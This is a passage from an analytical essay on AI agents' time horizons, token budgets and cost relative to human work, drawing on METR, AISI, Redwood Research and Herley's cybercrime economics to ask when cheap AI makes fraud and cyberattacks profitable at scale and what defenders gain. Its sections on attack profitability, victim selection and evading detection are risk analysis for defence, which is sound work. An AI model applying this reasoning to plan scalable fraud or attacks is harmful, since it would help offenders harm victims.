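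A person's wages for a task are proportional to t, so if the price per token stays the same, the efficiency ratio is proportional to t^(1 − k). With the exponent k between 0.7 and 1.0, a task 100 times as long would have an efficiency ratio between one and four times as high. On tasks that agents can solve, their cost advantage therefore does not shrink as the tasks get longer, and it may grow. This applies to the cheapest successful runs, and the pattern could differ for typical runs.

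Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap stops agents on those tasks first. One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's set of narrower hacking tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens.

The best models had an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours on the hacking tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. If the cap had been the only limit, raising it 20-fold should have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold, because k is no greater than 1. The horizon lengthened only sevenfold, so lack of capability also limited the models.

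Newer models gained more from a larger token budget, which made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that hacking horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double about every three months.

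This seems to conflict with Redwood Research's analysis of METR's data, in which capping AI spending at a small fraction of the human cost barely slowed the growth of the horizon. But Redwood's cap rises with the length of the task, because a longer task costs more in wages, while AISI's stays at the same number of tokens. Evaluators who want to treat short and long tasks alike should let the cap grow with human time.

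Larger token budgets do not help on every task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models on five benchmarks outside hacking. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

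Models can gain much more from repeated tries when researchers tell them whether each answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, repeated tries added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. AISI gave models this feedback in its hacking tests, so its longer horizons apply to agents that can tell when they have succeeded.

Some earlier tests found little benefit from longer runs. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model often used up its budget on a hacking benchmark, yet a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models as general-purpose agents and found that the gains from longer runs plateaued. Neither result contradicts AISI's, because a model with no way of solving a task can use up any budget without succeeding. Both results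 mean that evaluators have to check whether a model's score has stopped rising before treating it as a measure of what the model can do.

Human working time is a better guide to a model's average performance than to its performance on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that overall success rises steadily with the logarithm of the token budget. They also found that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will be able to solve, which is what someone worried about one particular harmful task needs to know.

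### Whose working time

The time a task takes depends on who does it. METR's timed workers, whom it calls baseliners, had about five years of relevant experience on average but were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. A model with a 100-minute horizon based on the contractors' times would have a horizon of about 6 to 20 minutes based on the maintainers' times.

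METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours, though someone who already knows the project would be faster. This convention is sensible, but evaluators need to apply it consistently across domains. If one evaluator times newcomers and another asks veterans for estimates, one task could look harder than another even when both are equally hard for the model.

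Only 286 of the 558 human attempts on the two sets of longer tasks succeeded. METR left out the failures when it calculated task lengths, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons that would not apply to a model. But this makes hard tasks look shorter, because the times come only from people who finished. If METR treated a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours, its task lengths would increase, and so would the models' horizons.

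For OSWorld, METR did correct for failure by dividing the human time by the human success rate, which is also how cost per success is calculated. A two-hour task that half the people fail would count as a four-hour task. The correction is reasonable when people fail at random and can try again, but much less so when half of them lack a skill the task requires.

Times vary widely even among successful attempts. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

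The choice of curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and removing them made it steeper. Both horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable parameters, so they are not independent measurements.

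METR's horizon estimates are very uncertain. It put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The long-run trend is more reliable than any single model's score, because an error that affects all models in the same way changes their horizons without changing the growth rate much.

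### Comparing models with people directly

Using a fixed success rate of 50% is also a problem because METR's human workers would not have reached it on the longest tasks either. A curve fitted to their results gives them a 50% horizon of only 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with human reliability at each task length instead. Its human-relative horizon is the task length at which the model's curve and the human curve cross. GPT-5 was more reliable than the workers on tasks shorter than about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones.

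On this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The essay concludes that METR's figures may understate how quickly models are approaching human performance.

The measure becomes unreliable when the two curves have nearly the same slope. For Opus 4.5, the slopes were −0.40 for the model and −0.38 for the workers, and the curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The essay warns against taking that number literally. It then assumes that better-motivated people would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the 22% implied by METR's data, which lowers Opus 4.5's horizon to 35.9 minutes.

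The expenditure horizon has the same weakness because it also depends on where two curves cross. METR believes its workers had too little incentive to finish long tasks, so the human curve is probably too low for those tasks, where errors in it shift the crossing point most. The essay is right that human performance should not mean a fixed success rate at every task length, but the available human data are too weak to support the measure it proposes instead. That measure also keeps METR's task lengths, along with any errors in them.

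### Difficulties without a common unit

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* argues that hours, however accurately measured, cannot put all tasks on one scale of difficulty, because tasks are hard in different ways. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard as Shannon's. Digging a canal takes physical effort, factoring an enormous number takes computation, and persuading a hostile leader to end a war takes influence over another person.

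The essay also argues that benchmarks favour the kinds of work AI does best. METR's collection includes only tasks with a precise goal and an automatic check, and developers can train models on that kind of task. Much of the work people find hardest has no known test for success, so a long time horizon on checkable tasks may be poor evidence of how well AI can do it.

Defenders reply that the time horizon can be useful without a theory of difficulty. One commenter on the essay compares the measure to scaling laws, the observed patterns linking a model's size and training to its performance. Researchers relied on those laws before anyone could explain them. Another commenter points out that AI and human minds have different limits, so a scale can be useful for AI even if it doesn't make sense of human achievements.

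Kwa and colleagues tested part of the objection by rating their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. This supports using the horizon to track progress, though few of METR's tasks are as messy as ordinary work. It is not evidence that an hour of one kind of work is as hard for a model as an hour of another.

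METR accepts that horizons on its time-horizon measure differ between domains by orders of magnitude and that some sets of tasks have no meaningful horizon. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Elsewhere, METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for what models find difficult. It defends only the growth rate of horizons on software and research tasks, which is a much narrower claim than that human time measures difficulty in general.

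An evaluator can use human time to compare two software tasks, at least on average, but needs a separate time horizon for phone calls or laboratory procedures before comparing them with software tasks. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one 1,000-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could divide up the problems. By the same rule, a deceptive message that takes a person five minutes to write is a five-minute task even if someone sends a million of them.

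## Why AI is cheap at some tasks and fails at others

Two tasks that each take a person an hour can cost vastly different amounts to complete with an AI agent. Researchers have offered several overlapping explanations, each of which implies a different set of tasks that AI should do cheaply.

| Explanation | AI should be cheap at | AI should struggle with |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can train models on results that a computer can check | Mathematics, programming | Business strategy, choosing a research direction |
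| Agents can check and correct their own work | Rebuilding a program that already exists | Decisions whose results arrive late |
| Large jobs split into parts that need little context | Software with many separate features | Systems whose parts all affect one another |
| The necessary knowledge is in writing | Editing a codebase | Managing a university's grant accounts |
| The work needs no physical action | Analysing data | Building and adjusting laboratory equipment |

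### Checks during training and during work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A computer can score answers to mathematics problems, or run a program's tests, millions of times without human help. Nobody can score a business strategy that way, because its results may take years to arrive. Toner, of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of planning a child's summer camps. The job is not intellectually difficult, but a developer would have trouble writing a rule to score the plan.

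Being able to check its work easily also helps a model after training. An agent that can test its own program can find a fault, fix it and test again, so one bad decision rarely ruins the project.

Suppose a project has 200 parts and an agent gets each part right 95% of the time. Without any checks, the chance that all 200 parts work is about 1 in 29,000. If the agent tests each part and redoes the ones that fail, and the tests catch 19 faults in 20, the chance rises to 59%. The retries add only about 5% to the cost, not counting the tests.

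In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt puts more weight on whether an agent can check its own work during a task than on whether developers can check results in training. His impression is that agents do far worse on tasks that only developers can easily check than on tasks the agents can check themselves. He thinks they do only somewhat better on those tasks than on ones that nobody can easily check. AISI's token-budget study fits this view, since a larger budget raised scores much more on hard mathematics than on medical advice.

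Models are also good at some work that no computer can score, so checks cannot be the whole explanation. Toner notes that AI is already very good at building a relationship with one person through text. Models may have learned this from the vast amount of human conversation in their training data, in which case plentiful examples can partly replace a check. Toner contrasts this with running a video call with many people who have different interests and goals, or building trust with a supplier over years. Far less text shows how to do either.

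Other work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. One of Toner's colleagues manages the research centre's finances through several awkward university websites. Some of the guidance is out of date, so the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and stay on good terms with them. METR says its own tests are self-contained, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project.

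Physical work is another obstacle. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds a part for an experiment, finds that it doesn't quite work, works out why and builds another. Some materials research is much easier to automate because a machine can mix a compound and measure its properties without a person.

### Months of software work

In April 2026, Greenblatt described trials in which he gave agents two software projects that he thought would each take one person 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. One result matched or came close to beating a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind.

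The agents worked with little human help. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing instructions, much of which he could reuse, and sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to continue. They tended to stop before attempting any serious improvement, and their code was low quality.

The agents did less well on an AI research problem that involved improving something people had already optimised heavily. Greenblatt tentatively estimated that they made as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and just over a week. The results could be measured, but progress depended on new ideas. The agents had few good ones, chose poorly among them and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

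Greenblatt estimated from this and other evidence that the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He thought this was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks. In the 200-part example, tests that catch 19 out of 20 faults also lengthen the 50% horizon about 20-fold, so good tests alone could account for a gap of this size.

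These trials are better evidence of capability than of efficiency. Greenblatt defines his horizon by letting the agents spend about as much as a person would cost, so the efficiency ratio could be as low as 1. He also does not name the projects, and he estimated the months of effort himself. Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program for $251, is stronger evidence that such work can be cheap.

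In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR reached a similar view of what agents can do. One test suite includes 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, by the suite's own estimates. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra also points to agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Either would take a person weeks or months, and a simple reading of the agents' measured time horizons would not have predicted that agents could do it.

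One reply is that these projects are large but not long in METR's sense, because many people or agents could split the work. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A year of programming may instead consist of hundreds of features that each take a day or two, and an agent with a horizon of a few days could build them all.

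Greenblatt accepts part of this. He notes that much software is "just a large number of different things that need to get done". He also says that software that runs across many machines, or is built around complicated algorithms, is much harder to create piece by piece. If tests were all that mattered, such software should be nearly as easy for agents as other programs with good tests.

But division alone would not produce a working program. In the 200-part example, the work is already in small pieces, and it still almost always fails unless something catches the faulty ones. Dividing the work makes each piece small enough for an agent to handle, but tests are needed to stop errors from adding up. Large software projects often allow both division and testing, so they are poor evidence for deciding between the two explanations.

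### METR's November 2026 update

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025.

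METR's previous estimate, published in January in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), was a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 110 days for the November figure. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the choice of tasks can change the estimate by just as much. METR's older set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period.

The length of the horizon is less certain than its growth. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference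 between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

Models did worse in METR's tests of judgment, which were designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Press accounts disagree about the evaluation designs. Newsroom America relays a report that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both findings could be true if the bar is basic competence, which a design could meet without being useful to the staff. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar, which is harder to reconcile with Newsroom America's account. The accounts agree that models are weaker at this work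 than at programming.

Other results fit the same pattern. METR had earlier found that agents perform substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an automatic test. Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work produced nothing that Epoch would have accepted without changes.

The models may have designed poor evaluations because the work has no automatic check, or because they lacked information that METR's staff have about their own needs. The philosophy result is more informative because an argument fits easily into a prompt, so the size of the job, missing documents and the lack of a body are unlikely causes. The most likely reason for the models' weakness is therefore the lack of a checkable answer, although the test involves only one kind of judgment.

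Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. One reason is that work that is hard to score in training is also hard to score in an evaluation.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Workplace records, unlike benchmarks, show how agents perform on tasks that people needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance is still uneven.

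EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed more tasks without human intervention in October than in March. Their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they assigned harder work as the agents improved, the real gain was larger.

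Fitting METR's curve through the middle of these two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which implies a doubling time of about five months. This estimate is rough because each month has only two points, but October's horizon is still far below the working week in METR's update.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam finds an even larger gap at 80% success. He estimates METR horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's general index of capability. These estimates are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research and that the gap is growing.

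Part of the gap may arise because the two measures are based on different people's working times. METR's times come from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a 2.2-hour horizon for them might correspond to 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer. The upper end would close the gap with METR's result at 50% success. Naam is right that METR's figure does not describe an employee's week, but the comparison does not show that the benchmark is wrong about the tasks it contains.

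For a company deciding whether to use an agent, the relevant comparison is the employee's time. An employee who already knows the project finishes sooner and costs less per result, which lowers the efficiency ratio. Employees' unwritten knowledge can therefore make AI relatively expensive even on tasks it can do.

OpenAI's figures also differ by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code that runs finished models for users. Both jobs are done entirely on a computer, so the need for physical action cannot explain the difference. Code that serves many users at once often runs across many machines, and Redwood Research describes such software as hard to build piece by piece. Its faults may also appear only under heavy use, so a quick test could miss them. But the tasks were not matched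 for length, which may explain some of the difference.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at public prices. An eight-hour day of a researcher's time costs half as much at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for its NanoGPT study. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents. Low prices per task can evidently add up to very high spending when people find enough work for the agents.

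### Whether the profile will even out

Toner argued in an October 2025 talk that AI's abilities may stay very uneven even as they improve. AI could still eventually surpass people at nearly everything, and cause great disruption before then. Toner compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing between two plates, where the temperature eventually evens out but intense hot and cold patches last until late in the mixing.

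The main reasons are the task differences described above: whether anyone can check the result, whether the context is written down and whether the work is physical. Toner adds that some settings are adversarial. Nobody is trying to make a scientist's AI fail in the laboratory, but an agent on the open web may meet hackers, and a military system certainly has enemies. Models have become harder to trick, but a determined attacker can still often succeed. Harmful uses are also adversarial because victims and security teams resist, so a test without active defenders may overstate how well an agent would do.

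Many people expect the unevenness to disappear. Some think AI will soon be able to replace a remote employee without any change to the workplace. Others think that once AI can do AI research, it will find ways to fix its own weaknesses.

The second version has gained support from METR's investigation of research at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The public version of its findings leaves out much of the evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

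Faster research may not improve every ability equally. Greenblatt finds that models' judgment improves much more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. He suggests that outside the areas where developers can train on scored results, judgment improves mainly through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He estimates that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall. Much AI research also needs expensive experiments, and in April he thought AI was at least several years from choosing these as well as the best human experts. Automated research might therefore first improve the abilities that are cheap to test, making AI's abilities more uneven for a time.

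Computer use is the best example of a gap that has narrowed, since it lagged much further behind software in 2025 than it does now. The gap may have narrowed because a computer can check whether a file or form ended up in the right state, which gives developers something to train on. Evaluation design has no such check, but it has also improved, from clearly below METR's bar to somewhere near it in a year. So a weakness in judgment is not permanent, but it may take longer to fix.

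The evidence favours Toner's view for at least the next few years. Particular weaknesses disappear, sometimes within a year or two, but the strongest abilities keep improving too. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months on METR's tasks and every five months on OpenAI's internal ones, the ratio between them would nearly double in a year, even though AI would have improved greatly at both.

### Which harmful tasks should come first

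If checks matter as much as this evidence suggests, the first harmful tasks that AI does efficiently are likely to be those with fast, clear and cheap feedback. Fast feedback allows many attempts in a day, and clear feedback lets the agent identify which attempt worked. Cheap feedback lowers the cost per success. In the earlier example, $2 attempts that work one time in ten cost $20 per success only if failures are obvious. If each attempt also needs an $86 expert review, the cost rises to $880.

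By this reasoning, AI should become efficient at many cyberattacks early, because an attempt to break into a computer system often succeeds or fails within seconds. Laboratory work should come much later, because experiments are slow and expensive and their results can be ambiguous.

It is harder to predict when AI will become efficient at fraud. A criminal may wait days to learn whether a victim will pay, but each failed message costs almost nothing. Models also learned to write convincing text from human examples, without needing data on which messages had deceived anyone, so AI could become efficient at fraud earlier than the feedback would suggest. The prediction would fail if AI became efficient first at harmful tasks with slow and costly feedback. It would also add little if the time humans take on cyberattacks, fraud and laboratory work were an equally good guide to the order in which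 AI becomes efficient at them.

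## How low cost turns a capability into harm at scale

Most harmful activities involve more than one task. A fraudster has to find a victim, win their trust, obtain the money and keep it. AI might do one of these steps for a few cents and be no help with another, so the efficiency ratio for one task is a poor guide to how much cheaper the whole activity becomes.

### A chain of steps

Suppose an offender gives each step of an activity to a person or an AI, whichever is cheaper. If step i costs hᵢ with a person and aᵢ with an AI, the activity costs the sum of min(hᵢ, aᵢ) over all the steps. Both costs are per success, so they include failed attempts. If the AI can't do a step, aᵢ is infinite and a person has to do it.

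Suppose an activity requires $1,000 of human work. If AI can do $900 of that work 100 times more cheaply, that part now costs $9. The rest still costs $100, so the total is $109, about 9 times cheaper. If AI can do only $500 of the work, the total is $505, about 2 times cheaper. In general, if AI does work that made up a share f of the original cost, and does it r times more cheaply, the whole activity becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/r) times cheaper. The figures below are illustrations, not measurements of any real crime.

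| Share of the original cost that AI takes over | AI 10 times cheaper | AI 100 times cheaper | AI free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

As AI gets cheaper, the steps that still need a person soon make up most of an activity's total cost. Suppose AI takes over the work that accounted for 90% of the original cost, at a hundredth of what a person charges. The activity becomes 9.2 times cheaper, and making the AI free would raise that only to 10. Handing half of the remaining human work to the AI at the same hundredth of the price would raise it to about 17. An evaluator who wants to know whether an activity is about to become much cheaper should watch the steps that still need a person more closely than the price of tokens.

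A bottleneck can also limit the amount of harm. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) gives the example of stolen bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who accept a transfer from the victim's account and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can accept one or two transfers before further ones start to bounce. A gang that recruits 50 mules a month can therefore empty at most about 100 accounts a month, however cheaply it steals passwords. Herley thinks this explains why stolen bank credentials reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar.

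### Why feasible attacks often do not happen

Most people neglect basic online security, yet only a small fraction of them are harmed by internet crime in any year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, attributes this to the economics of attacking in bulk. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

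Herley's condition is that the average gain from an attack must exceed its average cost. The average gain takes failed attempts into account, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. An attack that costs $10 a try and earns $500 one time in 100 loses $5 on average, even though each success looks very profitable. If AI made each try about 9 times cheaper, the same attack would earn almost $4 on average. A moderate fall in cost can therefore make an unprofitable attack worth repeating for as long as there are victims.

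How much cheaper an attack has to get depends on how rare profitable victims are. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and an attacker needs one success in 20 tries to cover costs. By Herley's formula, the attacker must find a visible sign about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Such a sign would be hard to find. Even after decades of medical research, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

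Cheaper attempts relax this requirement. If costs fell 9-fold, one success in about 180 tries would be enough, and the sign would need to be only about 55 times as common among victims as among other people. A sign as informative as a mammogram would be enough if the attacker could profit from one success in 690 tries, which would require a 35-fold fall in cost. While human work still accounts for a tenth of the original cost, costs can fall 10-fold at most, so the attack stays unprofitable unless AI also gets better at picking victims.

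*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), another of Herley's papers, applies this reasoning to email fraud. The first email costs the scammer little to send, but corresponding with everyone who answers costs a lot, and most of the sceptical people who answer will never pay. An absurd story puts them off at the start and leaves only the most gullible. If AI handled the correspondence for almost nothing, scammers would lose little by writing to sceptical people and could tell more believable stories.

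Herley also distinguished scalable attacks, whose cost barely grows with the number of victims, from attacks that need effort for each victim. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who spends effort on each victim has to pick victims worth well above the average, which works only if wealth is visible and highly concentrated. In 2014 Herley counted messages tailored to the recipient among the attacks that need effort for each victim. An AI that tailors messages for a cent each would blur the distinction, because each victim would still take some effort, but too little to hold attackers back much.

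The prices and revenues in this work are more than a decade old, and criminals can now collect ransoms through cryptocurrency payments that no bank can reverse. The profit condition is less dated, but it applies only to attackers who want money. An attacker who wants to cause damage needs neither money mules nor a profit, so steps that AI can do cheaply could matter more for sabotage than for equally difficult technical theft.

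### How many failures an offender can afford

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a simple model where an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. The chance of success is then 2^(−t/h), where t is the time the task takes a person and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Ord calls h a half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

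If the offender can start again after each failure, the expected number of attempts is 2^(t/h). The table compares this with a case where each failure has a 10% chance of ending the effort, perhaps because a bank blocks the account or the police make an arrest. The last column uses a slower decay, described below.

| Task length in half-lives | Success in one attempt | Expected attempts | Eventual success with a 10% risk per failure | Expected attempts with slower decay |
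|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 91% | 2 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 77% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 6% | 16 | 40% | 4.9 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 256 | 4% | 11 |

An offender can easily make 16 attempts when each costs a few dollars and nobody notices the failures. But an offender who can't tell which attempt succeeded has to pay for tests or act on a 1-in-16 chance of picking the right one.

When a single failure ends the attempt, only the chance of succeeding on the first try matters. Under the half-life model, an offender who can accept only a 1% risk of failure can use an agent only for tasks up to about a seventieth as long as its half-life. For an agent with a 12-hour half-life, that is about ten minutes of work. Harm that tolerates failure can therefore occur long before harm that needs stealth or has to work the first time, even if both use the same skill.

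Ord has since dropped the constant failure rate and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepts a reanalysis of METR's data in which the rate falls during a task. The chance of success on a task of length t becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k), where h is the agent's half-life, and this matches the half-life model when k is 1. For AI agents k is about 0.6, and for people about 0.37. A lower k makes long tasks easier than the half-life model implies and short ones harder. For a task eight half-lives long, the expected number of attempts an AI agent needs to succeed drops from 256 to 11. But the longest task that an agent with a 12-hour horizon completes 99% of the time shrinks from ten minutes to about 40 seconds.

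METR's own curve fits the data slightly better still, and its 99% horizons are about 20 times as long as those from the slower-decay model. Ord concludes that such horizons are very uncertain. None of these curves is strong enough evidence to promise that an agent will fail or succeed at a task far from its 50% horizon.

Retries may also help less than the slower decay suggests. Ord pointed out in 2025 that averaging over easy and hard tasks produces a curve that flattens even if the failure rate is constant within every task. The estimate of 11 attempts would then be too low for the harder tasks, and no number of retries would help with tasks the agent never solves, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed.

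### What defenders gain

Defenders can use efficient AI too. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) of CSET asks how many more defences it would take to hold off a much larger number of attacks. Copies of the same attack usually all fail or all succeed against a given target, so today's automated attacks gain little from repetition. Lohn considers what would happen if AI made every attempt different.

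If an attacker has to get past n defences and each one fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

With ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 0.1%. Each further defence cuts an attempt's chance of success by a factor of 2.3, so defenders can offset a thousandfold increase in attempts by adding eight or nine more.

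This is encouraging for a company with many independent layers of security, but much less encouraging for a person on the phone with a scammer, whose only defences may be their own judgement and the bank's checks. With two defences of the same quality, 18% of attempts get through, so the number of victims rises a thousandfold if scammers make a thousand times as many attempts.

The advantage also shrinks if attackers learn. In another version of Lohn's model, a defence stays broken once an attacker has found a way past it. With 15 defences that each fail one time in 20, an attacker who learns needs 285 attempts, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁹ for one who doesn't. The outcome then depends on how likely the defender is to detect each attempt. If that chance is 5% and a detected attacker has to start again, an attacker gets through about one time in 2 million, and 100,000 attackers together have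 less than a 5% chance of even one breach. With a 1% chance of detection, the same formula gives about 5,700 of the 100,000 getting through.

Lohn presents the models as a starting point, and they don't settle whether AI will raise detection rates or help attackers stay hidden. Their main lesson is that attackers benefit more from being able to fail without punishment than from cheap attempts. In the example, cutting the detection rate from 5% to 1% helps attackers more than a 100,000-fold increase in their numbers.

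Defenders can also add obstacles that AI can't remove. Lohn mentions requiring a human's approval for risky actions and locking accounts after failed attempts. Herley suggests small charges for sending messages, and fake bank accounts that waste attackers' effort. A charge of one cent per message is negligible for an ordinary user but comes to $10,000 for someone sending a million, however cheap the model gets.

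### Falling prices

The balance changes over time because AI gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Scoring 75% cost 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

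If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 in model fees today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. But the rate depends on how long models have been able to do the task. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. So the cost of a harmful task that has only just become possible could fall faster than average.

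| Years from now | Falling 13-fold a year | Falling 4.7-fold a year | $900 of AI falling 13-fold a year, plus $100 of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $77 | $213 | $169 |
| 2 | $6 | $45 | $105 |
| 3 | $0.46 | $10 | $100 |

The last column applies the chain of steps. After two years, almost all the savings have arrived, and further price cuts barely matter.

Other estimates of how fast costs are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds a median fall of 73-fold in the cost of running Artificial Analysis's index. Its weighted average is 32,000-fold, but this drops to 27-fold when one outlying group of models is left out. Costs are clearly falling, but 13-fold is a rough middle value.

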